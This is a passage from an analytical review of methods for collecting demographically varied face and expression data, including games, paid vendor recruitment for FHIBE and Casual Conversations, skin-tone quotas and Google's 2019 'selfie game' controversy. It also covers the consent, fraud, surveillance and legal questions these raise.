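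Li and colleagues saw part of this problem when they asked whether their classifier would collect only pictures like those it was trained on. They argued that more players would bring more variety, but that holds only if the software can recognise the new players' expressions. Their practical remedies seem more useful. One was to set a separate threshold for each expression, and another was to compare players with pictures of their own seven expressions, recorded beforehand. With this comparison, a player's smile does not have to resemble the smiles in the original web images.

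Shingjergji, Urlings and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Explainability in Facial Emotion Recognition and Gamification for Data Collection*, scored players by their facial movements instead. In Facegame, the player has five seconds to copy the face in a photograph. Software lists the movements it detects in each face, such as a raised brow or a dropped jaw. If $P$ is the player's set of movements and $T$ is the target's, the score is

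$$\text{score} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|},$$

the number of movements the two faces share divided by the number that appear in either. If the target has four movements and the player makes three of them plus one extra, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. A picture with a high score receives the target's emotion label.

Thirty-six people took part, 22 men and 14 women aged 25 to 55, with a mean age of 34. This is a wider age range than in many campus studies, but it includes no children or older people, and the researchers did not report ethnicity. Each person made 30 attempts, and the experiment produced 636 pictures.

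Shingjergji and colleagues added these pictures to small training samples from two web-scraped sets. Average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 33.2% on one and from 51.3% to 51.9% on the other. Each average covers five test samples of 300 images, so the gains amount to about six and nine more correct answers out of 1,500. Chance could easily produce differences that small. The game pictures also made the training samples about 50% larger, and the researchers did not test whether the same number of extra web images would have helped as much. Facegame shows that such a game can collect usable labels, but it does not show that the players' pictures improved a model.

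### Posed and exaggerated faces

Players who act out fear are seldom afraid. Washington and colleagues call this a limitation of GuessWhat, but ethics committees do not let researchers frighten or sadden young children to get better pictures. GuessWhat's emoji prompts can add to the problem because they show cartoons with exaggerated expressions, which children may copy.

Scoring rules can have a similar effect. Shingjergji and colleagues warn that their score reflects only whether a movement is present, not how strong it is, so exaggerated expressions can pass. *EmojiHeroVR* (2024), which describes a virtual-reality headset game, identifies the further risk that players learn which expressions the software scores highly and adjust their own to match. Partly for this reason, its developers had three students relabel 2,590 images by hand. Players under time pressure may also look stressed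 or frustrated when prompted for a different expression.

Li and colleagues, however, found that their web images were more exaggerated than their players' faces. A classifier trained on web images scored only 31% on the game pictures, while one trained on game pictures scored 64% on the web images. That comparison may overstate the advantage of the game pictures, because the researchers appear to have built the game classifier by further training one that had already been trained on the web images. Still, a web search for "angry" probably favours obvious anger, whereas a game that compares players with their own earlier pictures can accept a slight frown.

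Some recent projects use play to draw out real feelings. In *CG-MER* (2025), pairs of people played an emotional card game while a camera recorded each player's face. This may produce more natural expressions than acting on command, but the sessions took place in a dedicated room with constant lighting, so they lacked the main advantage of a home game. *Hugging Rain Man* (2024) also used expression games with autistic children, but an experimenter sat with each child and asked for the expressions.

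### Who plays, and who keeps playing

*ASL Sea Battle* (Bragg, Caselli and colleagues, 2021) notes that several research games, for tasks such as labelling images or folding proteins, have reached millions of users. Those games do not collect images of players' faces, and having many players does not show that they are demographically varied.

Their own game, based on the board game Battleship, collects videos of American Sign Language that also show the signer's face. Each square on the board has a sign instead of a grid reference, and a player attacks a square by filming themselves making its sign. The opponent watches the video and taps the matching square, which labels the video, or asks for another if they can't match it. Earlier prototypes failed for reasons that would also apply to expression games. In one, players had to sign quickly to keep a bird in the air, which distorted their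 signing.

The study had 20 participants, recruited through email lists and personal contacts. Ten were deaf or hard of hearing and ten were hearing, and 17 of the 20 were women. The deaf participants were aged 24 to 70 and the hearing participants 20 to 33, probably because the researchers recruited through both Deaf community contacts and sign-language classes. Participants needed a smartphone to take part. The game collected videos more slowly than a plain recording app, partly because players had to wait for each other's turns.

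In a summary for general readers, the BU Deaf Center says that more people contribute when it feels like play, and that the data then reflects the community more fully. The study does not test this, because the researchers recruited every participant and gave each of them both apps to try. The summary also reports that many deaf players wanted to add variety so that tools would work for signers like them. That motive could matter for face data if people from underrepresented groups share it. The game also led to a much larger community collection called ASL Citizen. Some of the same researchers have since explored plain crowdsourcing tasks for collecting signs (Bragg, Glasser and colleagues, 2022, *Exploring Collection of Sign Language Videos through Crowdsourcing*).

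Moving collection online does not by itself widen the sample, because recruitment still determines who takes part. *Chehre* (2026), a video dataset, asked volunteers to act out 40 emojis on a web page that let them record themselves anywhere. It did not use a game. It recruited 280 people from a North American university, and 203 finished. Of those, 156 were women and 45 were men, with a mean age of 20.

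Home games also exclude people who lack a compatible device or cannot read a supported language. GuessWhat requires a compatible phone or tablet, an internet connection and a parent who can read one of the available translations. *Effects of Social Interaction Mechanics in Pervasive Games* describes a mobile game meant to make older adults more active. Five of the study's 32 participants had to borrow a phone, one because they had none and four because theirs could not run the game. Surveys would still count owners of incompatible phones as smartphone users, so ownership figures overstate how many people a game can reach.

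Many participants drop out. In the same study, 14 of the 32 older adults had left by the end of the fourth week. *Feasibility, Enjoyment, and Language Comprehension Impact*, a study of a tablet story game for kindergarteners, reports that 32 of 82 children dropped out. The study did not compare these children with those who stayed, but it cites an earlier home-reading programme in which children with younger or less educated parents were more likely to leave.

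The nearest evidence for autistic children comes from *Who benefits most?*, a trial of a training programme that parents carried out with their preschoolers. The odds of dropping out were about three times as high for families who worked alone as for those who worked with a speech and language therapist. Among the families working alone, children with more severe social symptoms and weaker language comprehension were more likely to leave. The programme was not a game, but GuessWhat requires a similar effort from parents at home. If similar children drop out of GuessWhat, its pictures will underrepresent those whose expressions may be hardest to read.

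Game elements do not reliably keep people in a study. In *Young Adults' Engagement With a Self-Monitoring App for Vegetable Intake*, the group with a game-like app and no social support lost the most people in the first week, but final completion rates did not differ significantly between the game and standard versions. Women were more likely than men to finish. A vegetable-tracking app is a distant comparison for face games, and young men might well prefer a game about shooting down bombs. The result is mainly a reason to record who leaves as well as who joins.

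### Consent when the player is a child

Before playing GuessWhat, parents sign an electronic form that also covers the child's own agreement. After each session they can delete the video, share it with the research team only or share it publicly. Families can use the game without sharing anything, so children whose parents want to keep the videos private still get the therapy. Because parents choose after each session, they can see what they are about to share, which isn't possible with a form signed at a museum stand. The researchers did not report how many families played but shared nothing, so outsiders can't tell how much self-selection shaped the data.

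A parent's consent also covers only their own child. Huynh and colleagues found that siblings or friends sometimes appeared on screen with the player, and they discarded videos with many such frames because they could not tell which child a diagnosis referred to. A visiting friend's parents may never have seen the consent form, so a home game needs a way to catch videos that show other children before they are uploaded, just as a public booth needs a screen behind the players.

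The Stanford team does not publish its full collection because the videos contain health information, but other researchers can apply for access under an agreement with the university. Restricted access suits videos of children, who may object years later to a choice their parents made. It also makes it harder for outsiders to check who is in the data, so the team's own counts by age, gender, ethnicity and skin tone matter more than they would for a public dataset.

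## Paid recruitment to demographic targets, and where it went wrong

A developer who knows which groups are missing from a dataset can set a target for each group and pay people to take part until it is met, whereas a museum stand or a phone game recruits whoever turns up. Paid recruitment gives some control over ancestry and skin tone, which the London, Tokyo and Stanford projects mostly left to chance. It is also expensive, and paying participants creates problems of its own. Most of the public datasets made this way are evaluation sets.

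### How Sony AI recruited people for FHIBE

The best-documented case is FHIBE, Sony AI's test set of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Sony AI hired data vendors, which are companies that find and pay people to supply data. According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony AI compared ten vendors on the diversity of their workers, their prices and any complaints against them, then gave six a trial and chose four. Three vendors supplied the pictures in the end.

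Sony AI asked for roughly equal numbers of people in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. Recruitment then went as follows:

1. Before starting, each vendor told Sony AI where it would recruit, what its advertisements would look like and how much it would pay in each country. Hutiri and Hoag's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (2025) gives these rules.
2. The vendor invited people to take part. The invitation had to state the purpose and the pay range, and warn that the pictures would be public and that somebody might misuse them, for instance to make deepfakes.
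3. Candidates took a short English test, because all the project's materials were in English, and signed a consent form.
4. Each participant sent in up to ten pictures of themselves. They reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, along with details such as hair type and the weather in the picture.
5. The vendor checked the pictures and forms, and Sony AI checked them again.

Participants could send old pictures if the camera dated from 2011 or later. Sony AI preferred pictures taken at least a week apart. Otherwise, the person had to be in different clothes and a different place each time. The pictures showed a wide range of scenes and came from 785 camera models, which a studio could not have matched. Because people sent in their own pictures, nobody from the project saw most participants in person.

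The vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment was 12 times the applicable minimum. They could not reward participants for recruiting others, and they could not help participants sign up, since a helper might rush them past the consent form. Sony AI gave up referral sampling to reduce the risk of pressure on participants.

Participants can withdraw from FHIBE at any time and keep their payment. Sony AI promises to act within 30 days, replace the pictures with similar ones where possible, and tell everyone who has downloaded the dataset to delete the old version. But the consent form states that withdrawal can't affect software that others have already derived from the data. Sony AI records who downloads the dataset but doesn't track what they do with it, so it relies on them to delete the old version.

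Bystanders had not consented, so Sony AI used an image generator to paint over them and over private details such as licence plates. This changed about 10% of the pictures. Xiang and colleagues compared several models' results on the pictures before and after the edits and found no significant difference.

### What the checks removed

Only 36% of the pictures that Sony AI collected reached the published dataset.

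| Stage | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Collected from the vendors | 28,703 |
| Removed for poor quality or breaking the specifications | 6,868 |
| Removed for faulty consent or copyright forms | 5,855 |
| Removed as suspicious | 3,848 |
| Published | 10,318 |

Most of the remaining 1,800 or so probably went when Sony AI randomly thinned out groups that had more pictures than it needed.

The suspicious pictures are the more worrying loss, because someone who wants the fee can download a stranger's photographs, or borrow a relative's, and claim to be the person shown. An automatic image search found apparent copies online for 70 participants, though 62% of its matches were false. Reviewers also looked for contradictions, such as a landmark that did not fit the country the participant had given. Altogether, they removed pictures of 1,718 people, leaving 2,017 people.

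To estimate how much fraud they had missed, they chose 400 of the remaining people at random and searched for their pictures by hand. They found the pictures of 14 people online, or 3.5%, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. If the rate was the same among the people they did not search for, about 57 of them also have pictures online. This estimate of fraud leaves out other people's pictures that never appeared online, such as a relative's holiday photographs, and it may include people who submitted their own pictures.

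The removed pictures were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin, and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the pay rules encouraged this. Vendors offered more for people from groups that were hard to find, such as older people, so it was more profitable to pose as a member of those groups. The minimum-wage rule rewarded people who claimed to live in a high-wage country. These explanations are speculative but plausible, and the same weakness would affect any quota system with extra pay for scarce groups. Impostors may make up a larger share of the apparent members of a scarcer group, so the checks will remove a larger share of that group.

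Meeting participants in person would largely prevent impersonation, but a team could hardly do that in 81 countries. A live video call might be a compromise, though it would cost money and deter some honest people.

### FHIBE's costs and remaining gaps

Sony AI paid the vendors nearly $308,500, or $10.75 per picture collected. Because it discarded most of the pictures, each published one cost about $30. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform added around $450,000, bringing the total to roughly $74 per published picture and $380 per person. These figures exclude the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers over two to three years.

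At $30 per picture, a dataset the size of MS-Celeb-1M, which has 10 million scraped pictures, would cost $300 million before fixed costs. The price per picture would probably fall at that scale, particularly if each person gave more pictures. Even so, paying people on FHIBE's terms is affordable for an evaluation set but very expensive for a large training set.

The table compares where the images in FHIBE and the videos in the two versions of Casual Conversations come from. Meta made Casual Conversations for the same purpose as FHIBE. Xiang and colleagues calculated the shares.

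| Region | FHIBE | Casual Conversations v1 | Casual Conversations v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 44.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% | 0% | 49.8% |
| Europe | 4.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4.2% | 0% | 42.5% |
| North America | 6.0% | 100% | 7.7% |

FHIBE did not reach its target of equal groups. People of African and Asian ancestry and younger people are overrepresented, while older people and those with lighter skin are underrepresented. The racial skew is nearly the reverse of that in scraped datasets, so paid recruitment can change the mix of ancestries and skin tones in a dataset. FHIBE did less well on age, the attribute that the museum and cafeteria projects widened most easily.

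Some groups could not take part in FHIBE, which has no children and nobody over 75. The English test excluded people who can't read English, who in many countries are likely to be poorer or less educated. Only 0.3% of the images, about 30, come from low-income countries. Sony AI also excluded residents of mainland China and of four US states. A count by ancestry would not reveal most of these exclusions, because a person of Chinese ancestry in Canada is counted in the same group as one in Shanghai.

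The pictures also vary less than scraped ones. People mostly stand near the centre of the frame, fairly close to the camera. Xiang and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, which is higher when the images in a set are less alike. FHIBE scored 69.6, well above the second Casual Conversations set (41.9) but below COCO (86.2) and FACET (93.5), two sets built from existing photographs. Many models did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets, so a good result on it may somewhat overstate a model's performance.

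FHIBE's terms prohibit its use as training data, except to develop tools that detect or reduce bias. This is partly because testing a model on images it was trained on gives unreliable results. The ban also keeps participants' faces out of image generators. Developers can use FHIBE to find which groups a system fails on, as Sony AI did in its own tests, but they must recruit other people to fill the gaps in their training data.

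### Meta's Casual Conversations sets

Meta took a simpler approach and paid people to talk to a camera. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version of the dataset, which contains 45,186 videos of 3,011 adult actors in Atlanta, Houston, Miami, New Orleans and Richmond. The actors gave their own age and gender. Eight raters judged each person's Fitzpatrick skin type, and the dataset uses their most common answer, with votes they were unsure of counting half.

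The participants were close to evenly split by age and gender, and about a third fell into each pair of skin types (I and II, III and IV, V and VI). This is good evidence that paid recruitment can reach a target for skin tone, at least in five cities with large Black and Hispanic populations. But the pairs are broad, so the third with types V and VI could include few people with the darkest skin. Hazirbas and colleagues also chose not to label ethnicity, because raters' judgments could be biased, so nobody can check the balance of ancestry.

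The balance was useful. Meta had used some of the same videos in a deepfake-detection contest, and Hazirbas and colleagues matched 4,945 of the contest's test videos to the actors' details. All five winning detectors struggled to identify fake videos of people with skin types V and VI, which the contest's overall ranking had not shown.

For the second version, vendors collected 26,467 videos of 5,567 paid participants in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam. Porgali, Albiero and colleagues (2023) report in *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* that participants answered a set question or read a passage from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, translated into their own language where necessary. Asking people to read a set text makes impersonation harder than asking for photographs, because an impostor can't easily find a video online of a stranger reading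 it.

Participants could describe their age, gender, language and disabilities, skip any of these questions, and withdraw their data later. Annotators rated skin tone on both the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. Recruiting across more countries did not produce an even mix of ages and genders within each one. Most participants were under 40, and the median age was 25 in India, compared with 34 in the United States. The Indian participants also included many more men than women, so a developer would find few older Indian women to test a system on.

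Xiang and colleagues point out that the second version gives no details of how Meta obtained consent, and that the videos mostly show a head and shoulders indoors. Both points are fair, though Xiang and colleagues built a competing dataset. Head-and-shoulders videos are also adequate for many face tasks, such as unlocking a phone.

Meta restricted the first version of Casual Conversations to evaluation because it came from one country and was relatively small. The licence for the second version allows some training, but not on the labels for age, gender, disability and physical features. Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023) describes the dataset's main purpose as testing models that have already been trained.

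Researchers still rely on both. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) uses them to test models that process images, sound and video together. Neither version includes anyone recorded in Africa or Europe, so a model could do well on both and still fail for people there.

### A skin-tone quota on a German campus

The DAST dataset, published in 2026, is much smaller and sets its target by measured skin tone. Busch and colleagues take colorimeter readings of volunteers at Hochschule Darmstadt, a German university, and use them to assign each person to one of ten classes. They photograph everyone at five exposure levels, from strongly underexposed to strongly overexposed, which lets developers test whether software mistakes dark skin for a badly lit picture.

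The target for the first release is up to ten people in each class. The table shows who took part, from the lightest class (1) to the darkest (10).

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Women | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The quota worked for seven of the ten classes, which is impressive for a single campus. A sample that matched the university's students would probably have had far fewer people in classes 7 to 9. But the darkest class is empty. The quota also did not cover gender, and only 19 of the 80 people are women, including just one of the 18 people in classes 8 and 9. The dataset can therefore show how exposure affects software across most of the range of skin tones, but it provides almost no evidence about women with dark skin, the group that Gender Shades found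 commercial classifiers mislabelled most.

Busch and colleagues plan to raise the limit to 20 and then 30 people per class. That will help fill the empty cells only if they also set targets for women or recruit beyond the campus.

### Bounties instead of quotas

*Addressing Bias in Face Detectors using Decentralised Data collection with incentives* (M R, Lehmann and Blythman, 2022) proposes collecting pictures without vendors or quotas, through an online platform where anyone can upload them. A face detector would process each picture, and users would earn a bounty for pointing out a face it missed or something it wrongly identified as a face. Other users would verify the corrections. Contributors would keep ownership of their pictures, license them to the platform and receive a share of any revenue from models trained on them.

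A bounty for missed faces would automatically favour pictures of people whom the detector handles badly, including groups that nobody had listed, whereas a quota requires the developer to guess in advance which groups matter. But the bounty might equally favour pictures of faces behind scarves or in deep shadow, which are easy to produce and hard to detect. It could therefore pay for many difficult pictures without reaching more varied people.

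M R and colleagues retrained an existing system on FairFace, without running a paid collection of their own, and tested it on another public set. Accuracy rose from 92% to 97% for Black faces, from 91% to 96% for Asian faces and from 97% to 98% for White faces. These results support training on more balanced data, but they provide no evidence about incentives, because FairFace consists of Flickr pictures whose subjects were not paid and did not agree to take part.

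FHIBE suggests that the platform would have a serious fraud problem. Sony AI used vendors, signed forms and a team of reviewers to build that dataset, and still had to remove thousands of suspicious pictures. An open platform that pays for every useful upload would give people more reason to submit strangers' faces, and verifiers who check boxes around faces would have no way to know whose faces they are.

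### Google's "selfie game"

In 2019 Google needed varied faces for the face-unlock feature of its Pixel 4 phone, and people working on its behalf offered passers-by $5 gift cards for a scan. That October, the New York Daily News published accounts from several unnamed former workers, whom Google had hired through the recruitment firm Randstad.

According to Fortune's *Why did Google offer black people $5 to harvest their faces?* (2019), participants filled in a demographic survey and did tasks on a phone, such as following a dot on the screen, while the phone recorded their faces. Vice reports that the workers were told to call this a "selfie game" and invite people to play with the phone for a couple of minutes. If somebody asked whether the phone had taken a video, supervisors told the workers to say it had not really taken one.

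The workers also said they were told to approach people with darker skin and people whom a $5 card would tempt, including students and homeless people (Wong 2019, *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color*). One former worker recalled that homeless people were chosen because they were the "least likely to say anything to the media". According to Fortune, many participants later said they had not known what they had signed.

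Google told Vice that it was investigating and that the alleged deception would break its requirements for research with volunteers. The company said it aimed to make face unlock fair for a diverse range of people and secure for as many of them as possible. The accounts conflict on how much Google knew. The workers said that Google managers had directed the effort to find darker-skinned people and had joined calls about the collection, whereas Google implied that any dishonesty was the contractor's. Google suspended the collection within days, and Atlanta's city attorney wrote to ask the company whether its contractors had targeted Black homeless people.

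The main wrong, if the workers' accounts are accurate, was to hide the recording and to choose people because they were unlikely to complain. Seeking out people with darker skin was not in itself a fault. Sony AI, Meta and the Darmstadt team all did so, and a project that wants enough people from a scarce group generally has to. The hourly rate was not especially low either. If a session took five minutes, $5 amounts to $60 an hour, more than eight times the US federal minimum wage.

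The concealment also defeated the other protections. People who do not know that a company has a recording of their face have no reason to ask for its deletion, and they cannot weigh $5 against the risks. A game makes the recording easier to conceal because it gives people another reason to look at a camera. The Tokyo team avoided the problem by telling players about the cameras beforehand.

Fortune notes the irony that Google was trying to correct a bias in its data. When a company has too few images of one group and a product launch date to meet, low-paid temporary workers have to make up the shortage in time. Sony AI requires vendors to submit their advertisements and recruiting methods for approval, which guards against some of the problems this creates but would not catch a worker who says something different on the street.

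### Whether better coverage makes surveillance worse

Some campaigners object to the goal as well as the methods. After the Google story, Malkia Devich Cyril, founder of the racial justice organisation MediaJustice, argued that nobody should try to make face recognition more accurate on Black, Arab, Muslim and South Asian people or on undocumented migrants. Stanford CIS's *Google reportedly targeted people with 'dark skin' to improve facial recognition* quotes Cyril as saying that the technology fuels racial bias whether or not it is accurate, and that "no amount of money or informed consent is enough" to justify it while regulation is weak.

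The argument depends on who uses the system. Suppose the police watch a mostly Black neighbourhood more closely than others. A system that recognises Black faces poorly will miss many of the people on its watchlist, and better training data will help it find more of them. If the watchlist includes protesters or people with immigration problems, the improvement harms the group that supplied the pictures. Participants can't consent on behalf of neighbours whom the improved system will scan.

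The main reply is that inaccurate systems get used anyway. British police forces kept using the Cognitec software after officials learned of its bias, and better accuracy would have spared some Black women and Asian men a false match. People whom a system locks out of an exam or a job would benefit more directly, since they want the software to recognise them.

That reply is convincing for errors that the affected person would want fixed, but evidence of bias does sometimes stop a deployment, as the pause in Essex showed. If fixing the bias removes the strongest legal or political argument against a system, campaigners lose an argument that has worked. Whether this matters more than the harm from errors depends on how likely a ban or strict regulation is without evidence of bias, which varies by country.

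A second response is to restrict how people can use the pictures. FHIBE's terms forbid users to identify the participants, or to use the dataset to evaluate tools for law enforcement or emotion recognition, though the terms can't stop users who ignore them. These restrictions respect participants who would not want to help the police, but they also mean that a laboratory checking whether police software wrongly matches Black women can't use FHIBE and has to recruit its own volunteers, as the National Physical Laboratory did.

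A third reply, from Xiang and colleagues, is to ask first whether more pictures are needed. They worry about "hypervisibility", where groups that already attract unusual scrutiny have still more of their data collected. When their tests found that face verification worked less well for people who use "she/her/hers", they traced the gap to greater variation in hairstyle. A developer could make the model less sensitive to changes of hair instead of collecting more women's faces. Such alternatives will not always exist, because some of the training experiments found that adding people from the worst-served group helped that group most.

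The objection is therefore strongest against large training sets for systems that search for people without their knowledge. It is much weaker against test sets, or against software that checks one person's identity at their own request. Google collected its images for that kind of software, but a company that holds varied faces could later use them for other purposes unless its consent form rules that out.

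### Laws that require and restrict the same data

European law restricts the collection of face data but also requires representative data for some face systems. Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, training and testing data for high-risk systems must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used. The high-risk list includes software that identifies people at a distance, such as a police search system, and software that recognises emotions or sorts people by sensitive traits. It excludes software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone's face unlock.

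The Act does not set a minimum number of people per group. A developer could read "representative" as matching the shares of the local population, which may leave some groups too small to test, as in the invented town. The Act's reference to the people on whom the system will be used supports a stricter reading, but regulators and courts have not yet settled how many people are enough.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, however, makes representative data harder to collect. It prohibits the use of biometric data to identify people, and of data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, and people must be able to withdraw it. A developer therefore needs permission to use both the faces and the group labels that would show that the faces are representative, and people who refuse will be missing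 from the data.

The AI Act includes its own exception to ease this conflict. Providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They have to secure the data, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and not pass it to anyone else. Because of the last condition, a company can use the exception for its own audit, but anyone who wants to publish a shared test set like FHIBE still has to obtain consent.

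Xiang and colleagues note that earlier consent-based datasets lacked data from places with strict rules, such as the EU. They designed FHIBE's consent process to comply with the GDPR and believe FHIBE is the first public dataset of its kind with consensually collected images from the EU. Even so, only about 450 of its images came from Europe as a whole. Scraped datasets include many Europeans but few who are older or from ethnic minorities, so a European developer would most need to recruit people from those groups.

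Scraping is becoming less available as a way around the problem. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that build or expand face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras. The Act's data rule for high-risk systems was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for systems such as police face search, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

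American rules vary by state. Illinois requires companies to get written permission before they collect scans of face geometry, and people can sue over violations. Texas and Washington also have biometric laws, and California has a general privacy law. Sony AI excluded residents of all four states from FHIBE. Hutiri and Hoag do not give the reason, but legal risk is the most likely one. Meta recorded some of its first set in Houston, so such a collection is possible under Texas law. More than a quarter of Americans live in the four states, so a company that excludes them all to reduce its legal risk also reduces its coverage.
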